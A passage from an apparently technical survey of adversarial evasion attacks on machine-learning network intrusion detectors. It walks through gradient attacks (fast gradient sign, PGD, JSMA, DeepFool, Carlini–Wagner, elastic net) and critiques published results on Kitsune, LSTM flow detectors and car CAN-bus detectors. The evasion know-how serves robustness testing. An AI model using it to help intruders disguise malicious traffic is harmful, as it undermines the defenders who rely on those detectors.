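| Carlini–Wagner | minimise distance, with a penalty for the wrong verdict | L2, with L0 and L-infinity versions |
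| Elastic net | minimise a mixture of two distances, with the same penalty | L1 and L2 |

### Spending a fixed budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

δ = ε × sign(∇loss(x))

With a budget of 0.3, the method lowers the linear detector's logit by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, to 0.45, and the detector still raises the alarm. With a budget of 1, the logit falls to −2 and the flow evades detection, but the change is more than twice as large as necessary. The change is minimal only if the tester happens to choose a budget of 0.429.

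The method assumes that neural networks behave almost linearly, so that small changes to many features add up. For example, with 80 features, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, moving every feature by 0.0375 would cancel a logit of 1.5. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit changed almost linearly between an image and a nearby adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found much more nonlinearity in the direction chosen by fast gradient sign than in a random direction. These findings can both be true if the logit follows a straight overall trend but its slope changes often.

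If the first gradient points the wrong way, a larger budget may not help, because it only moves the input further in the same direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that, on some datasets, the fast gradient sign method failed to fool the classifier on some images even with a very large ε.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from the original flow, or from a random point within the budget.
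2. Compute the gradient of the loss and take a small step that increases it.
3. Move the result back to the nearest point that is permitted and within the budget.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

The third step, projection, applies the constraints. If gaps may only grow and the L-infinity budget is 0.4, the attack sets any change below 0 to 0 and any change above 0.4 to 0.4.

Gradient attacks succeed far more often when they recompute the gradient at each step. Carlini and Wagner tried to make image classifiers give a particular wrong label, chosen at random, and searched for the smallest budget that worked. Fast gradient sign, which computes the gradient once, succeeded on 42% of handwritten digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs. An iterative version succeeded on 100% and 99%. The gap between the two attacks may be smaller for a detector with two verdicts, which has only one wrong label.

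Projected gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small step reduces the loss, even though a better point lies further away. Testers therefore repeat it from several random starts. Carlini and Wagner also warn that projection interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because it moves the input without the optimiser accounting for the change.

Either method can roughly find the smallest change if the tester repeats it with different budgets and keeps the smallest that works. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) presents an algorithm that adjusts the budget within a single run. It tightens the budget when the detector's verdict reverses and loosens it otherwise, so it closes in on the decision boundary from both sides.

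### Changing few features

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, to alter as few features as possible. The Jacobian is the table of gradients of every output with respect to every input. For each feature i, JSMA calculates how fast the score of the wanted label rises with that feature, and how fast the scores of all other labels fall:

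saliency(i) = (rise in wanted score) × (total fall in other scores)

A feature's saliency is zero if raising it lowers the target class's score or raises the other classes' combined score. JSMA changes the feature with the highest saliency by a fixed amount θ, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. It stops when the label changes or it has altered a set maximum number of features. A reversed version lowers features instead of raising them.

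With many labels, few single features pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues choose them in pairs. In their example, one pixel raises the wanted score by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, while another lowers the wanted score by 0.5 but lowers the others by 6. Neither pixel passes both tests alone, but together they raise the wanted score by 4.5 and lower the rest by 5.9. A detector whose benign and attack scores add to 1 doesn't have this problem, because anything that raises one score lowers the other equally. Saliency is then the square of the gradient, and JSMA picks the feature that changes the scores fastest.

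Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to make a classifier misread handwritten digits as any chosen digit 97% of the time, altering about 4% of the pixels on average. But JSMA doesn't reliably find the smallest set of features, because it chooses one step at a time and can't undo an early choice that turns out to be unnecessary. On a similar task, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the better of two versions of JSMA changed 45. Their attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It finds an adversarial example, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until it can no longer find one.

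The fixed step can also change a feature more than necessary. With θ = 1, the version that lowers features would reduce feature 1 of the linear detector by 1, when 0.75 is enough.

### Following the boundary

DeepFool applies the linear solution repeatedly. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current input, calculates the shortest L2 change that would bring the logit to zero, and makes that change:

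step = −z(x) × ∇z(x) / ‖∇z(x)‖²

If the real logit is still positive, DeepFool recomputes the gradient and takes another step. On a linear detector it finishes in one.

Suppose that lengthening one gap by d units gives a logit of 1.5 − 2d + 0.4d². The slope at the start is −2, so the first estimate is d = 0.75. The true logit there is 0.225, so the flow still counts as an attack. The slope has flattened to −1.4, which gives a second estimate of 0.911, where the logit is 0.010. A third step reaches 0.919, almost exactly on the boundary. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02.

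DeepFool needs no budget and is usually fast. On one digit classifier, it took 110 milliseconds per image and found slightly smaller changes than an earlier optimisation method that took more than 4 seconds. Fast gradient sign's changes were, on average, five times as large as DeepFool's.

With several features, however, DeepFool can reach the boundary somewhere other than its nearest point. Each step takes the shortest route to the current estimate of the boundary, but the estimate shifts, so the path bends. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) builds on it to find smaller ones. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 distance of 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own attack.

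The basic version also ignores constraints. A tester can enforce them by removing the entries for forbidden features from the gradient before each step. On the linear detector, this leaves only feature 2 and gives the correct answer of 1.5. On a nonlinear detector, it keeps the change within the constraints but makes it no more likely to be the smallest.

### Penalising the wrong verdict

Carlini and Wagner minimise distance directly. Since a strict requirement to reverse the verdict is hard for gradient methods to handle, they replace it with a penalty. For a detector with one logit, their L2 attack becomes:

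minimise ‖δ‖² + c × max(z(x + δ), 0)

The penalty vanishes once the flow counts as benign, and the constant c sets its weight relative to distance. For the linear detector, the best solution at c = 0.2 is (−0.2, +0.1, −0.05), which only lowers the logit to 0.975, because going further would add more to the distance term than it would take off the weighted penalty. At c = 0.571 the solution just reaches the boundary, at the same point as the exact L2 answer. Larger values have the same ideal solution, but on a neural network they make the search move quickly to any point beyond the boundary, with too little weight on distance.

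The attack therefore searches for c as well:

1. Choose a value of c and run gradient descent on the change.
2. If the verdict has not reversed, raise c. If it has, save the change and lower c.
3. Repeat, and keep the smallest change that reversed the verdict.

To compare different forms of penalty, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. They reported that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but never took more than a few minutes per image.

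They compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in average distance between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had favoured. Penalties based on the final score work badly when a model is very confident, because the score, unlike the logit, is then nearly flat. Lowering the logit from 10 to 9 lowers the score by less than 0.0001, so the gradient is too small to guide the search.

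This weakness had made defensive distillation look much better than it was. The defence trains a network in a way that makes its outputs extremely confident. This shrank many of the gradients so much that the computer rounded them to zero, and the success rate of earlier attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried.

Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by searching over an unrestricted number w and setting the pixel to (tanh(w) + 1) / 2, which always lies in that range. A tester could handle delays in the same way by writing each one as u², which can't be negative.

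The attack treats inputs as continuous and rounds them afterwards, which can undo a change that only just crosses the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Packet lengths and counts are whole numbers, like pixel values, so a tester has to check the detector's classification again after rounding.

Gradient descent can still get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner recommend several random starts. The L2 version also tends to change every feature slightly, because many small changes can add less to the L2 distance than one large one. That suits images, but it makes the result hard to read as a diagnosis.

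The elastic net attack reduces the number of changed features. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an L1 term with its own weight β:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c × penalty

With β = 0 this is Carlini and Wagner's objective. As β grows, the best solution for the linear detector uses fewer features:

| β | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
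| 0 | −0.571 | +0.286 | −0.143 | 1.00 | 0.655 |
| 1 | −0.70 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.707 |
| 1.5 or more | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ordinary gradient descent rarely leaves a feature at exactly its original value, so Chen and colleagues add a shrinkage step after each gradient step. It resets any feature that has moved by β or less to its original value and moves every other feature β closer to its original value. Of the successful examples it finds, the attack keeps the one with the smallest L1 distance or the smallest mixture of L1 and L2. If β is too large, the distance terms outweigh the penalty and the detector's classification never changes.

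### Every distance is an upper bound

If a search finds a change of size 0.8 that evades the detector, then 0.8 is enough, but a smaller change may exist. When a detector appears to need large changes, either it is robust or the search was weak. Carlini and Wagner note that proving a lower bound, below which no change can work, is sounder but much harder in practice.

The practical remedy is to run several methods on each input and keep the smallest change found. Scionis and colleagues built such combinations from current minimum-distance methods and compared them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They allowed 12,000 queries per input, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. Within that limit, their combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known distances on all 13 test models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity.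 Under L1, repeated searches from random starting points used more than three-quarters of the queries.

Even these "best known" distances are only the smallest that any of the tested methods found. The models were also image classifiers, so the searches involved no one-way changes or fixed features. A method that does well on images can do poorly under those constraints, which makes it more important to compare several methods on traffic.

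### Searching without the detector's gradients

Two standard black-box methods work by querying the detector. Zeroth order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient from the detector's scores. At two queries per feature, a full gradient for 80 features takes 160 queries, and the search needs a new gradient at each step. HopSkipJump needs only the detector's verdicts. It starts from an input that already gets the verdict the attacker wants and moves along the decision boundary towards the original input, using the verdicts at nearby points to choose a direction.

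An attacker can instead run any of the gradient methods on a substitute model. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, computed eight attacks on one neural network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a range of flow-based detectors, including decision trees and linear models. Projected gradient descent, fast gradient sign and DeepFool worked best, with median success rates between 82% and 88%. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack averaged 47%, while their L-infinity attack and JSMA had the lowest medians.

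A minimal modification is a poor choice for transfer because it stops just past the substitute's boundary, and another model's boundary may lie slightly further away. Methods that use their whole perturbation budget usually go well past the substitute's boundary. This probably explains much of the difference in success rates, although DeepFool's high rate doesn't fit this explanation. To improve transfer, Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, that makes the search continue until the logit is a chosen distance beyond the boundary. Alatawi changed only normalised flow features, so the success rates apply to modified feature values, not to modified packets.

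### Four methods against Kitsune

In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements and colleagues ran an early comparison of these methods on the intrusion detector Kitsune. Kitsune computes over 100 statistics for each packet and passes them in groups to small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. They train only on benign traffic, so they rebuild normal packets well and unusual ones badly. A final autoencoder combines the errors into a score, and a high score raises an alarm.

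The malicious traffic came from Mirai, a botnet of hijacked internet-connected devices. Clements and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1.0 and changed the statistics directly, without producing packets. They reported two sets of results. The first is for 1,000 randomly chosen benign inputs, and all four methods reversed the verdict on every one:

| Method | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
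| Fast gradient sign | 100 | 108 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| JSMA | 2.33 | 10.73 | 6.97 | 4.87 |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 100 | 7.44 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| Elastic net | 1.21 | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.49 |

The L-infinity figure for fast gradient sign is probably a misprint for 1.08. The method moves every feature by the same amount, so a total change of 108 across 100 features is 1.08 each, which also matches the L2 distance.

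The paper's main result is that an attacker can fool the detector by modifying 1.38 features on average, though that number appears only in the abstract. The table gives 1.21 for elastic net, and Clements and colleagues later reduced this to 1.09 and then 1.01 by raising β. Elastic net changed fewer features than JSMA, which was designed to change as few as possible.

The changes were very large, even though the L0 distance was just over one feature. Kitsune scales each statistic so that its values in the benign training traffic range from 0 to 1. An L-infinity distance of 4.49 therefore means the most altered statistic typically moved by more than four times its normal range.

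The direction of the attack is a bigger problem. Clements and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that disguises malicious traffic as benign, and an availability attack as one that makes benign traffic look malicious. They label the attacks in the table above as integrity attacks but started from benign inputs. Reversing the verdict on a benign input causes a false alarm, so the easy result appears to show false alarms rather than evasion. The labels may have been mixed up more widely, because the printed formula for turning scores into verdicts also assigns the larger "malicious" output to low-scoring, normal traffic.

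The second set of results carries the label of availability attacks. Clements and colleagues chose the 1,000 inputs whose scores were closest to the threshold, and their discussion implies that these were malicious:

| Method | Success | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 4% | 100 | 78.00 | 7.79 | 0.78 |
| JSMA | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 100% | 100 | 22.00 | 8.50 | 5.61 |
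| Elastic net | 100% | 8.74 | 21.71 | 8.14 | 3.60 |

If that reading is right, this table covers evasion, which was much harder. The two simpler methods almost always failed. Elastic net always succeeded but had to change about 8.7 features, seven times as many as before, with over four times the total change. These figures probably understate the difficulty, since malicious inputs far from the threshold would need larger changes. The fast gradient sign distances look small only because they average the 4% of inputs on which the method worked.

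Elastic net also found a smaller average L2 distance here than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises only L2, so Carlini–Wagner must have missed the minimum on at least some inputs.

The gap between the two tables fits how Kitsune works. One very abnormal statistic can raise the score above the threshold, whereas hiding an attack means correcting every statistic that makes it look abnormal. Clements and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the threshold is much closer to the benign data than to the malicious data.

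False alarms still matter, because an attacker who can trigger them at will could hide real alerts among them. But the paper is weak evidence that an intruder can evade Kitsune by changing one or two features. Han and colleagues provide stronger evidence of evasion. They attacked the same detector by inserting and delaying real packets, and did not try to keep the number of changed features small.

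## Attacking detectors that read packets in sequence

The search methods in the previous section assume that an input is a fixed-length list of numbers. A recurrent detector receives a list whose length varies from flow to flow, and it returns a score after every packet. Gradient methods still work, but a tester has to decide which scores to attack, and the effect of a change depends on its position in the flow.

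### What changes when the input is a sequence

The detector built by Hartl and colleagues takes 15 values per packet, so the five-packet web request from the first section becomes 75 numbers and a thousand-packet flow becomes 15,000. Under their rules, the client can change only five of the web request's 75 numbers.

Norms compare two inputs position by position, so they measure changes poorly when the number of packets varies. If the client inserts a small packet after packet 3, the norm compares the old packet 4 with the inserted packet, the old packet 5 with the old packet 4, and so on. One small insertion is then measured as a change to the whole rest of the flow. Hartl and colleagues list the lack of a natural distance between sequences among the difficulties of explaining recurrent networks. Their attack avoids the problem by keeping the number and order of packets fixed.

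The gradient also has to travel backwards through the network's memory. Write s(t) for everything an LSTM carries forward after packet t. The effect of packet 1 on the logit at packet 5 is a product of the effects at each step in between:

∂z(5)/∂x(1) = ∂z(5)/∂s(5) × ∂s(5)/∂s(4) × ∂s(4)/∂s(3) × ∂s(3)/∂s(2) × ∂s(2)/∂s(1) × ∂s(1)/∂x(1)

In an LSTM detector, a modified packet affects later scores most directly through the cell state, where each step multiplies the effect by the forget gate's value. If that value is 0.9, about 66% of the effect remains after four more packets, but only 0.003% after a hundred. If it is 0.99, 37% remains after a hundred. An attacker's influence over later scores therefore depends on which information the detector has learned to retain.

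A simplified memory shows why the position of a change matters. Suppose it keeps 0.9 of its value at each packet, adds that packet's contribution, and serves directly as the logit. Lowering one packet's contribution by 1 has these effects:

| Packet changed | z(1) | z(2) | z(3) | z(4) | z(5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.73 | −0.66 | −4.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −2.71 |
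| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If only the final classification counts, changing packet 5 is the most efficient choice. If the detector raises an alarm at the first suspicious packet, the attacker has to keep every score low, because later changes cannot withdraw an alarm. Early changes then achieve more. In a real LSTM, the gates also depend on the memory, so an early change can alter how much of later packets the network retains.

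For most attack types, the confidence of the detector by Hartl and colleagues rose over the first few packets and then stayed close to 1, and changes to later packets hardly affected it. An attacker would therefore probably target the first packets.

Experiments on recorded flows give the attacker an advantage, because the search can use the server's later replies to choose the length of packet 1. A live attacker has to guess those replies when sending packet 1.

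### Altering only lengths and gaps

Hartl and colleagues attacked their LSTM with full knowledge of its parameters. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's method to the L1 norm:

minimise ‖δ‖₁ + c × max(z(x + δ), −0.2)

During the search, projection undoes any change that breaks the three rules on lengths and gaps described earlier. The original method stops at a logit of zero, whereas this attack must reach −0.2, which corresponds to 55% benign confidence. This margin was not tested by replaying altered flows.

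With an L1 distance, the weight c mostly determines whether the search alters a flow at all. Suppose each unit of added delay lowers the logit by 0.5. That unit adds 1 to the distance and subtracts 0.5c from the penalty, so delaying the packet lowers their sum only if c is above 2. At c = 1 the search would leave the flow unchanged, and at c = 3 it would keep adding delay until the logit reached −0.2. This is consistent with the results of Hartl and colleagues. When they raised c, the share of altered flows and the average distance both grew, even though c doesn't affect the ideal distance for a flow that already evades. The newly altered flows presumably needed larger changes.

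The researchers could alter about 80% of attack flows at distances they considered acceptable. The paper doesn't convert those distances into bytes or milliseconds, so it is hard to judge how much an intruder would have to slow down or pad an attack.

They also compared Carlini–Wagner, at c = 1, with projected gradient descent and fast gradient sign. For a fair comparison, they gave the other two attacks an L-infinity budget equal to the average L-infinity size of the Carlini–Wagner changes. Carlini–Wagner disguised the most flows, while fast gradient sign was the quickest but disguised the fewest. Giving projected gradient descent a larger budget barely helped.

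Hartl and colleagues attribute the difference to using the logit instead of the training loss. For a single score, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, so the difference may come from how a search combines the scores of many packets. The loss gradient for a packet is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its attack score. A packet with a score of 0.999 contributes 0.001, while one with a score of 0.3 contributes 0.7. A search that raises the total loss is therefore driven mostly by packets that already look benign. A logit penalty applied to each packet would act only on packets that still look malicious, because it stops at −0.2.

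Some types of attack were much easier to disguise than others. Hartl and colleagues had expected this, because SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web request, looks more like ordinary traffic than a denial-of-service flood does. But a high detection rate did not reliably predict robustness. The detector easily recognised SlowHTTPTest, an attack that ties up a web server with very slow requests, yet small changes could hide it.

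Port scans of firewalled machines were the hardest attacks to disguise, and the detector never caught fewer than 66% of them. They make up 6.9% of all flows in this version of CIC-IDS-2017, or just over a quarter of the attack flows. If the tested flows followed the same proportions, the scans that were still detected would be about 18% of all attack flows. The method failed to alter 20% of attack flows, so these scans would be nearly all of its failures, and almost every other attack flow could be disguised. The scans may be hard to disguise because a firewall often ignores a probe, which leaves a flow with a single packet. The detector sets the first gap of every flow to zero, so the attacker could change only the packet's length.

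An intruder can pad and delay packets in practice, so these results are more realistic than most in this section, except for their assumption about the server's replies.

### The Adversarial Robustness Score

To compare detectors, Hartl and colleagues proposed the Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS), which averages the distances of the most easily altered half of the attack flows. For N flows, with ⌈N/2⌉ meaning half of N rounded up:

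ARS = (sum of the ⌈N/2⌉ smallest distances) / ⌈N/2⌉

A flow that the search fails to alter counts as having an infinite distance. Suppose a tester tries to alter six flows and succeeds with four, at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. The score is the mean of the three smallest distances, (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.53. If the tester had altered only two flows, the third smallest distance would be infinite, and so would the score. A higher score means a more robust detector.

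A single failed attack would make the average distance infinite. The median avoids this but can misrepresent unevenly spread distances. Hartl and colleagues admit that the 50% cut-off is arbitrary, but argue that an attacker who can disguise most flows has succeeded.

The score is also fairly quick to compute, because the search can stop before it finds evasions for the hardest flows. Suppose three of six flows now evade the detector, the furthest at a distance of 0.9, while an unfinished flow has moved only 0.3. That flow might still evade at a distance below 0.9, so the search raises c and continues. Once every unfinished flow has moved at least 0.9, the search treats the three evading flows as the easiest half and stops.

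The cut-off discards a lot of information, as four invented detectors show:

| Detector | Distances for six attack flows | ARS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, none, none | 0.53 |
| B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.01, 0.09, 1.5, none, none, none | 0.53 |
| D | 0.01, 0.01, none, none, none, none | infinite |

An attacker with a budget of 1 gets all six flows past detector B but only three past A. Detector C has the same score, although two flows evade it after almost no change. Detector D has a perfect score but still misses a third of the attacks after a change of 0.01. D is therefore easier to get past than A for an intruder who needs only one flow to get through.

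An infinite score can also mean that the search was weak, since every distance it finds is only an upper bound. The formula also allows a distance of zero for attack flows that the detector misses without any change. On UNSW-NB15, the LSTM already missed 27% of attack flows. Including them would lower the score sharply, so a tester should say whether they count.

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable either, because each dataset's scores are measured in its own standard deviations. The ARS is most useful for tracking one detector on one dataset, by attack type, alongside the curve Scionis and colleagues recommend, which shows missed flows at each budget.

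### Sequences of flow records

Many recent detectors described as recurrent don't read packets. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) trains an LSTM and a GRU on the ToN_IoT dataset, which has nine classes of attack and one of normal traffic. Each input is a window of five consecutive flow records, labelled with the class of the last one. The models do read a real sequence, but each record in it is a set of statistics summarising a finished flow.

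Both models classified 96% of unaltered windows correctly. A one-step fast gradient sign attack with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations cut this to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU. Maseno and colleagues then tried more budgets, and projected gradient descent, on a subset of the test data:

| Attack | Budget | LSTM accuracy | GRU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
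| Fast gradient sign | 0.03 | 74% | 78% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.05 | 66% | 71% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.10 | 60% | 52% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.03 | 64% | 75% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.10 | 33% | 35% |

The paper describes the LSTM as the more robust classifier in its main test, the one-step attack at 0.10, but the LSTM clearly leads only in that row of the table. The paper's text also gives different figures from the table for several of these settings, so the results don't reliably show that either model is more robust.

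A fall in accuracy can also include errors that don't help an attacker evade detection. The attack altered windows of every class, in whatever direction increased the error. It turned 15% of normal windows into false alarms for the LSTM and 29% for the GRU, and it made the models mistake one attack for another, which would still raise an alarm.

The published figures limit how many attacks could have evaded detection in the main test. Of the windows that the LSTM labelled normal under attack, 92% were normal. Correctly labelled normal windows can't exceed the overall accuracy of 61%, so normal traffic makes up at most 72% of the test windows, and attacks make up at least 28%. Attacks labelled normal make up at most about 5% of all windows, so at most about a fifth of the attack windows evaded the LSTM. The same calculation gives at most about an eighth for the GRU. A search specifically for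 changes that produce the normal label would probably evade detection more often.

No intruder could make these changes as computed. The attack could alter every standardised feature, regardless of who controls it, and the new values did not have to be consistent with each other. The windows also overlap, so most flows appear in five of them. Because the attack altered each window separately, it could give the same flow five different sets of values, while a real flow can have only one.

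The overlap probably inflates the clean accuracy too. Neighbouring windows share four of their five flows, and Maseno and colleagues split the windows into training and test data after creating them, so many test windows were close copies of training windows.

Maseno and colleagues also tested whether changes in a model's explanations could reveal an attack. They used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its input features according to how much each contributed. They computed SHAP values for each original window and its altered copy, then measured the average difference between the two sets and how many of the most influential features stayed the same. On 2,000 windows, a fixed rule using these measures caught 72% of the adversarial cases for the LSTM and 71% for the GRU, and wrongly flagged 15% and 14% of the rest. In a smaller test on 100 windows, a trained classifier outperformed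 the fixed rule.

This alarm would not work in practice as tested, because it compares each altered window with its clean original. An intruder sends only the altered traffic, so the defender has nothing to compare it with. In the smaller test, a case counted as adversarial only if the alteration had changed the detector's classification. The other cases were also altered windows, but the attack on them had failed. The alarm therefore learned to distinguish successful alterations from unsuccessful ones, rather than altered traffic from untouched traffic.

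### An LSTM with nothing to remember

The LSTM in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* receives 30 statistics about a finished flow as a single time step, so it doesn't read a sequence. An LSTM starts with an empty memory, so the forget gate multiplies zero and the memory update reduces to c(1) = i(1) × g(1). The forget gate therefore can't help filter out small adversarial changes as noise, which the paper suggests the gates might do. The model it calls a convolutional neural network (CNN) has six fully connected layers and no convolutions. In effect, the study compares two ordinary neural networks with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

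It trained all three on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices. For the forest, which has no gradient, it used adversarial examples computed on the CNN:

| Attack | Budget | CNN accuracy | LSTM accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.10 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
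| Projected gradient descent | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.10 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The paper concludes that high accuracy on clean data can be misleading, and it attributes the forest's collapse to the sharp thresholds in its trees. A simpler explanation may be a mismatch in how the two models' inputs were scaled, which could make the forest call every flow benign. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so such a forest would score 26.9%, almost exactly what this one scored at the smallest budget. Making the changes ten times larger had hardly any further effect. A tester who sees this pattern should run unaltered flows through the same pipeline before attributing the collapse to the trees.

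The features raise another doubt, because they include an identifier for each flow, both port numbers and the timestamp. Attacks on a test network usually run at set times, so a model can learn their timing instead of their traffic patterns. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 would move a flow's timestamp by 14 minutes. That could place it outside the period in which the attack ran and change the verdict for a reason unrelated to the traffic. An attacker can choose when to attack, but can't send a flow with a fractional port number or identifier. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that the altered samples would be broken packets.

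It also reports a "CLEVER" score for each attack class, as an estimate of the smallest change that would cause an error. It computes the score as the average distance between flows of the same class. This distance doesn't depend on the model, so the score, unlike the ARS, can't measure a model's robustness.

### Messages inside a car

In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that read real message sequences, though on a very different network. The control units in a car exchange short messages over a shared line called the CAN bus. The bus has no authentication, so an attacker who controls one unit can silence another and impersonate it.

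The study tested six detectors, all trained on normal traffic. Four of them, two LSTMs and two GRUs, read 39 messages and predict the next one. A fifth, CANdito, is an LSTM autoencoder that rebuilds blocks of 40 messages. The sixth examines each message on its own. Each detector raises an alarm when a message differs too much from the expected one.

Longari and colleagues changed only the contents of messages that the attacker had injected. They rounded each value to one that the message format can represent and did not change the timing. An attacker who controls a unit could send exactly these messages, which makes the changes more practical than those in the two preceding studies. The search stopped as soon as a message evaded detection.

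They compared a white-box attacker with two who know less. The grey-box attacker has only the detector's training data, and the black-box attacker has separate data from a similar car, which the experiment imitated by splitting each dataset in two. Both of these train a substitute model and transfer the attack. The table gives the average fall in detection rate, in percentage points, for three search methods. Two of them repeat small gradient steps and the third adapts DeepFool:

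| Attacker | Shrinking steps | L2 steps | DeepFool variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 8 | 20 | 31 |
| Grey-box | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Black-box | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Knowing the exact model helped the attacker a lot, but having its training data was hardly better than having similar data. When an intruder gradually moved a signal to a false value, the larger LSTM normally detected 63% of the attack messages. The L2 method cut this to 12% with full knowledge of the model, to 32–45% using other recurrent predictors trained on the same data, and to 48–56% using predictors trained on separate data.

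CANdito had the highest average detection rate against white-box attacks, at 71%, compared with 45% to 49% for the four predictors. The predictors rely heavily on the most recent message, and their windows slide forward one message at a time. Once an altered message evades detection, it becomes part of the input for the next prediction and pulls that prediction towards the attacker's values. CANdito's blocks don't overlap, and it gives the latest messages less weight.

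The detection rate rose in some transfer attacks. Longari and colleagues suggest that the changes made the attack more conspicuous, but some of the largest increases, of about 16 points, came in tests where the average change rounded to zero. A difference between the two sets of test messages seems a more likely cause.

Evasion often defeated the purpose of the attack. In several examples, the search moved the false signal so close to its normal value that the result was almost the same as no attack. In other cases, the changes were far from minimal. When the original attack sent random values, the DeepFool variant evaded the predictors by moving the most altered signal by an average of between 70% and 79% of its full range. Longari and colleagues had no test vehicle, so they could compare the shapes of signals but not observe how a car would respond.

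They also tested whether an attacker could prepare altered messages in advance, since the search is too slow for a live CAN bus. They took sequences that had fully evaded a predictor and looked for other points in the recording where they would also work. For two of the 12 message types, whose values change slowly, 95% of attempts succeeded when an average of 38 preceding messages matched the originals. The other ten types offered few such points, and an attempt usually worked only if nearly the whole window matched.

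An altered message evades a recurrent detector only if the detector is in the memory state for which the attacker computed the change. In a car, that state depends on what the other units have just sent. But if a detector starts each network flow with an empty memory, the attacker knows the starting state, so a change to the first packet should be much easier to reuse.

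## Using the smallest change to diagnose a detector

Testers can also use the search that finds evasions to explain a detector's mistakes. They take an input that the detector has mislabelled and look for the smallest change that corrects the label. They then treat the features that had to change, and the direction of each change, as the reason for the error. Marino and colleagues applied this method to intrusion detectors in 2018, using the NSL-KDD dataset.

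### Correcting a wrong verdict

Let x₀ be the misclassified record and x̂ its modified version. The search is:

minimise (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀)

subject to the model giving x̂ the correct class, with every feature of x̂ between its lowest and highest values in the training data

Q is a table of weights that the tester chooses. If only its diagonal entries are non-zero, the distance is a weighted sum of squares, q₁δ₁² + q₂δ₂² + …, so changing a feature with a large weight adds more to the distance. The choice of Q can change the explanation. For example, the earlier linear detector has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a logit of 1.5. If all features have equal weight in Q, the smallest change is (−0.571, +0.286, −0.143), and feature 1 appears most responsible. If feature 1 instead has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the smallest change is (−0.182, +0.909, −0.455), and feature 2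 appears most responsible, although the detector is the same. Marino and colleagues scaled every feature by its standard deviation but don't list the weights they used.

Like Carlini and Wagner, they replace the strict requirement on the class with a penalty:

minimise α × I × H + (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀)

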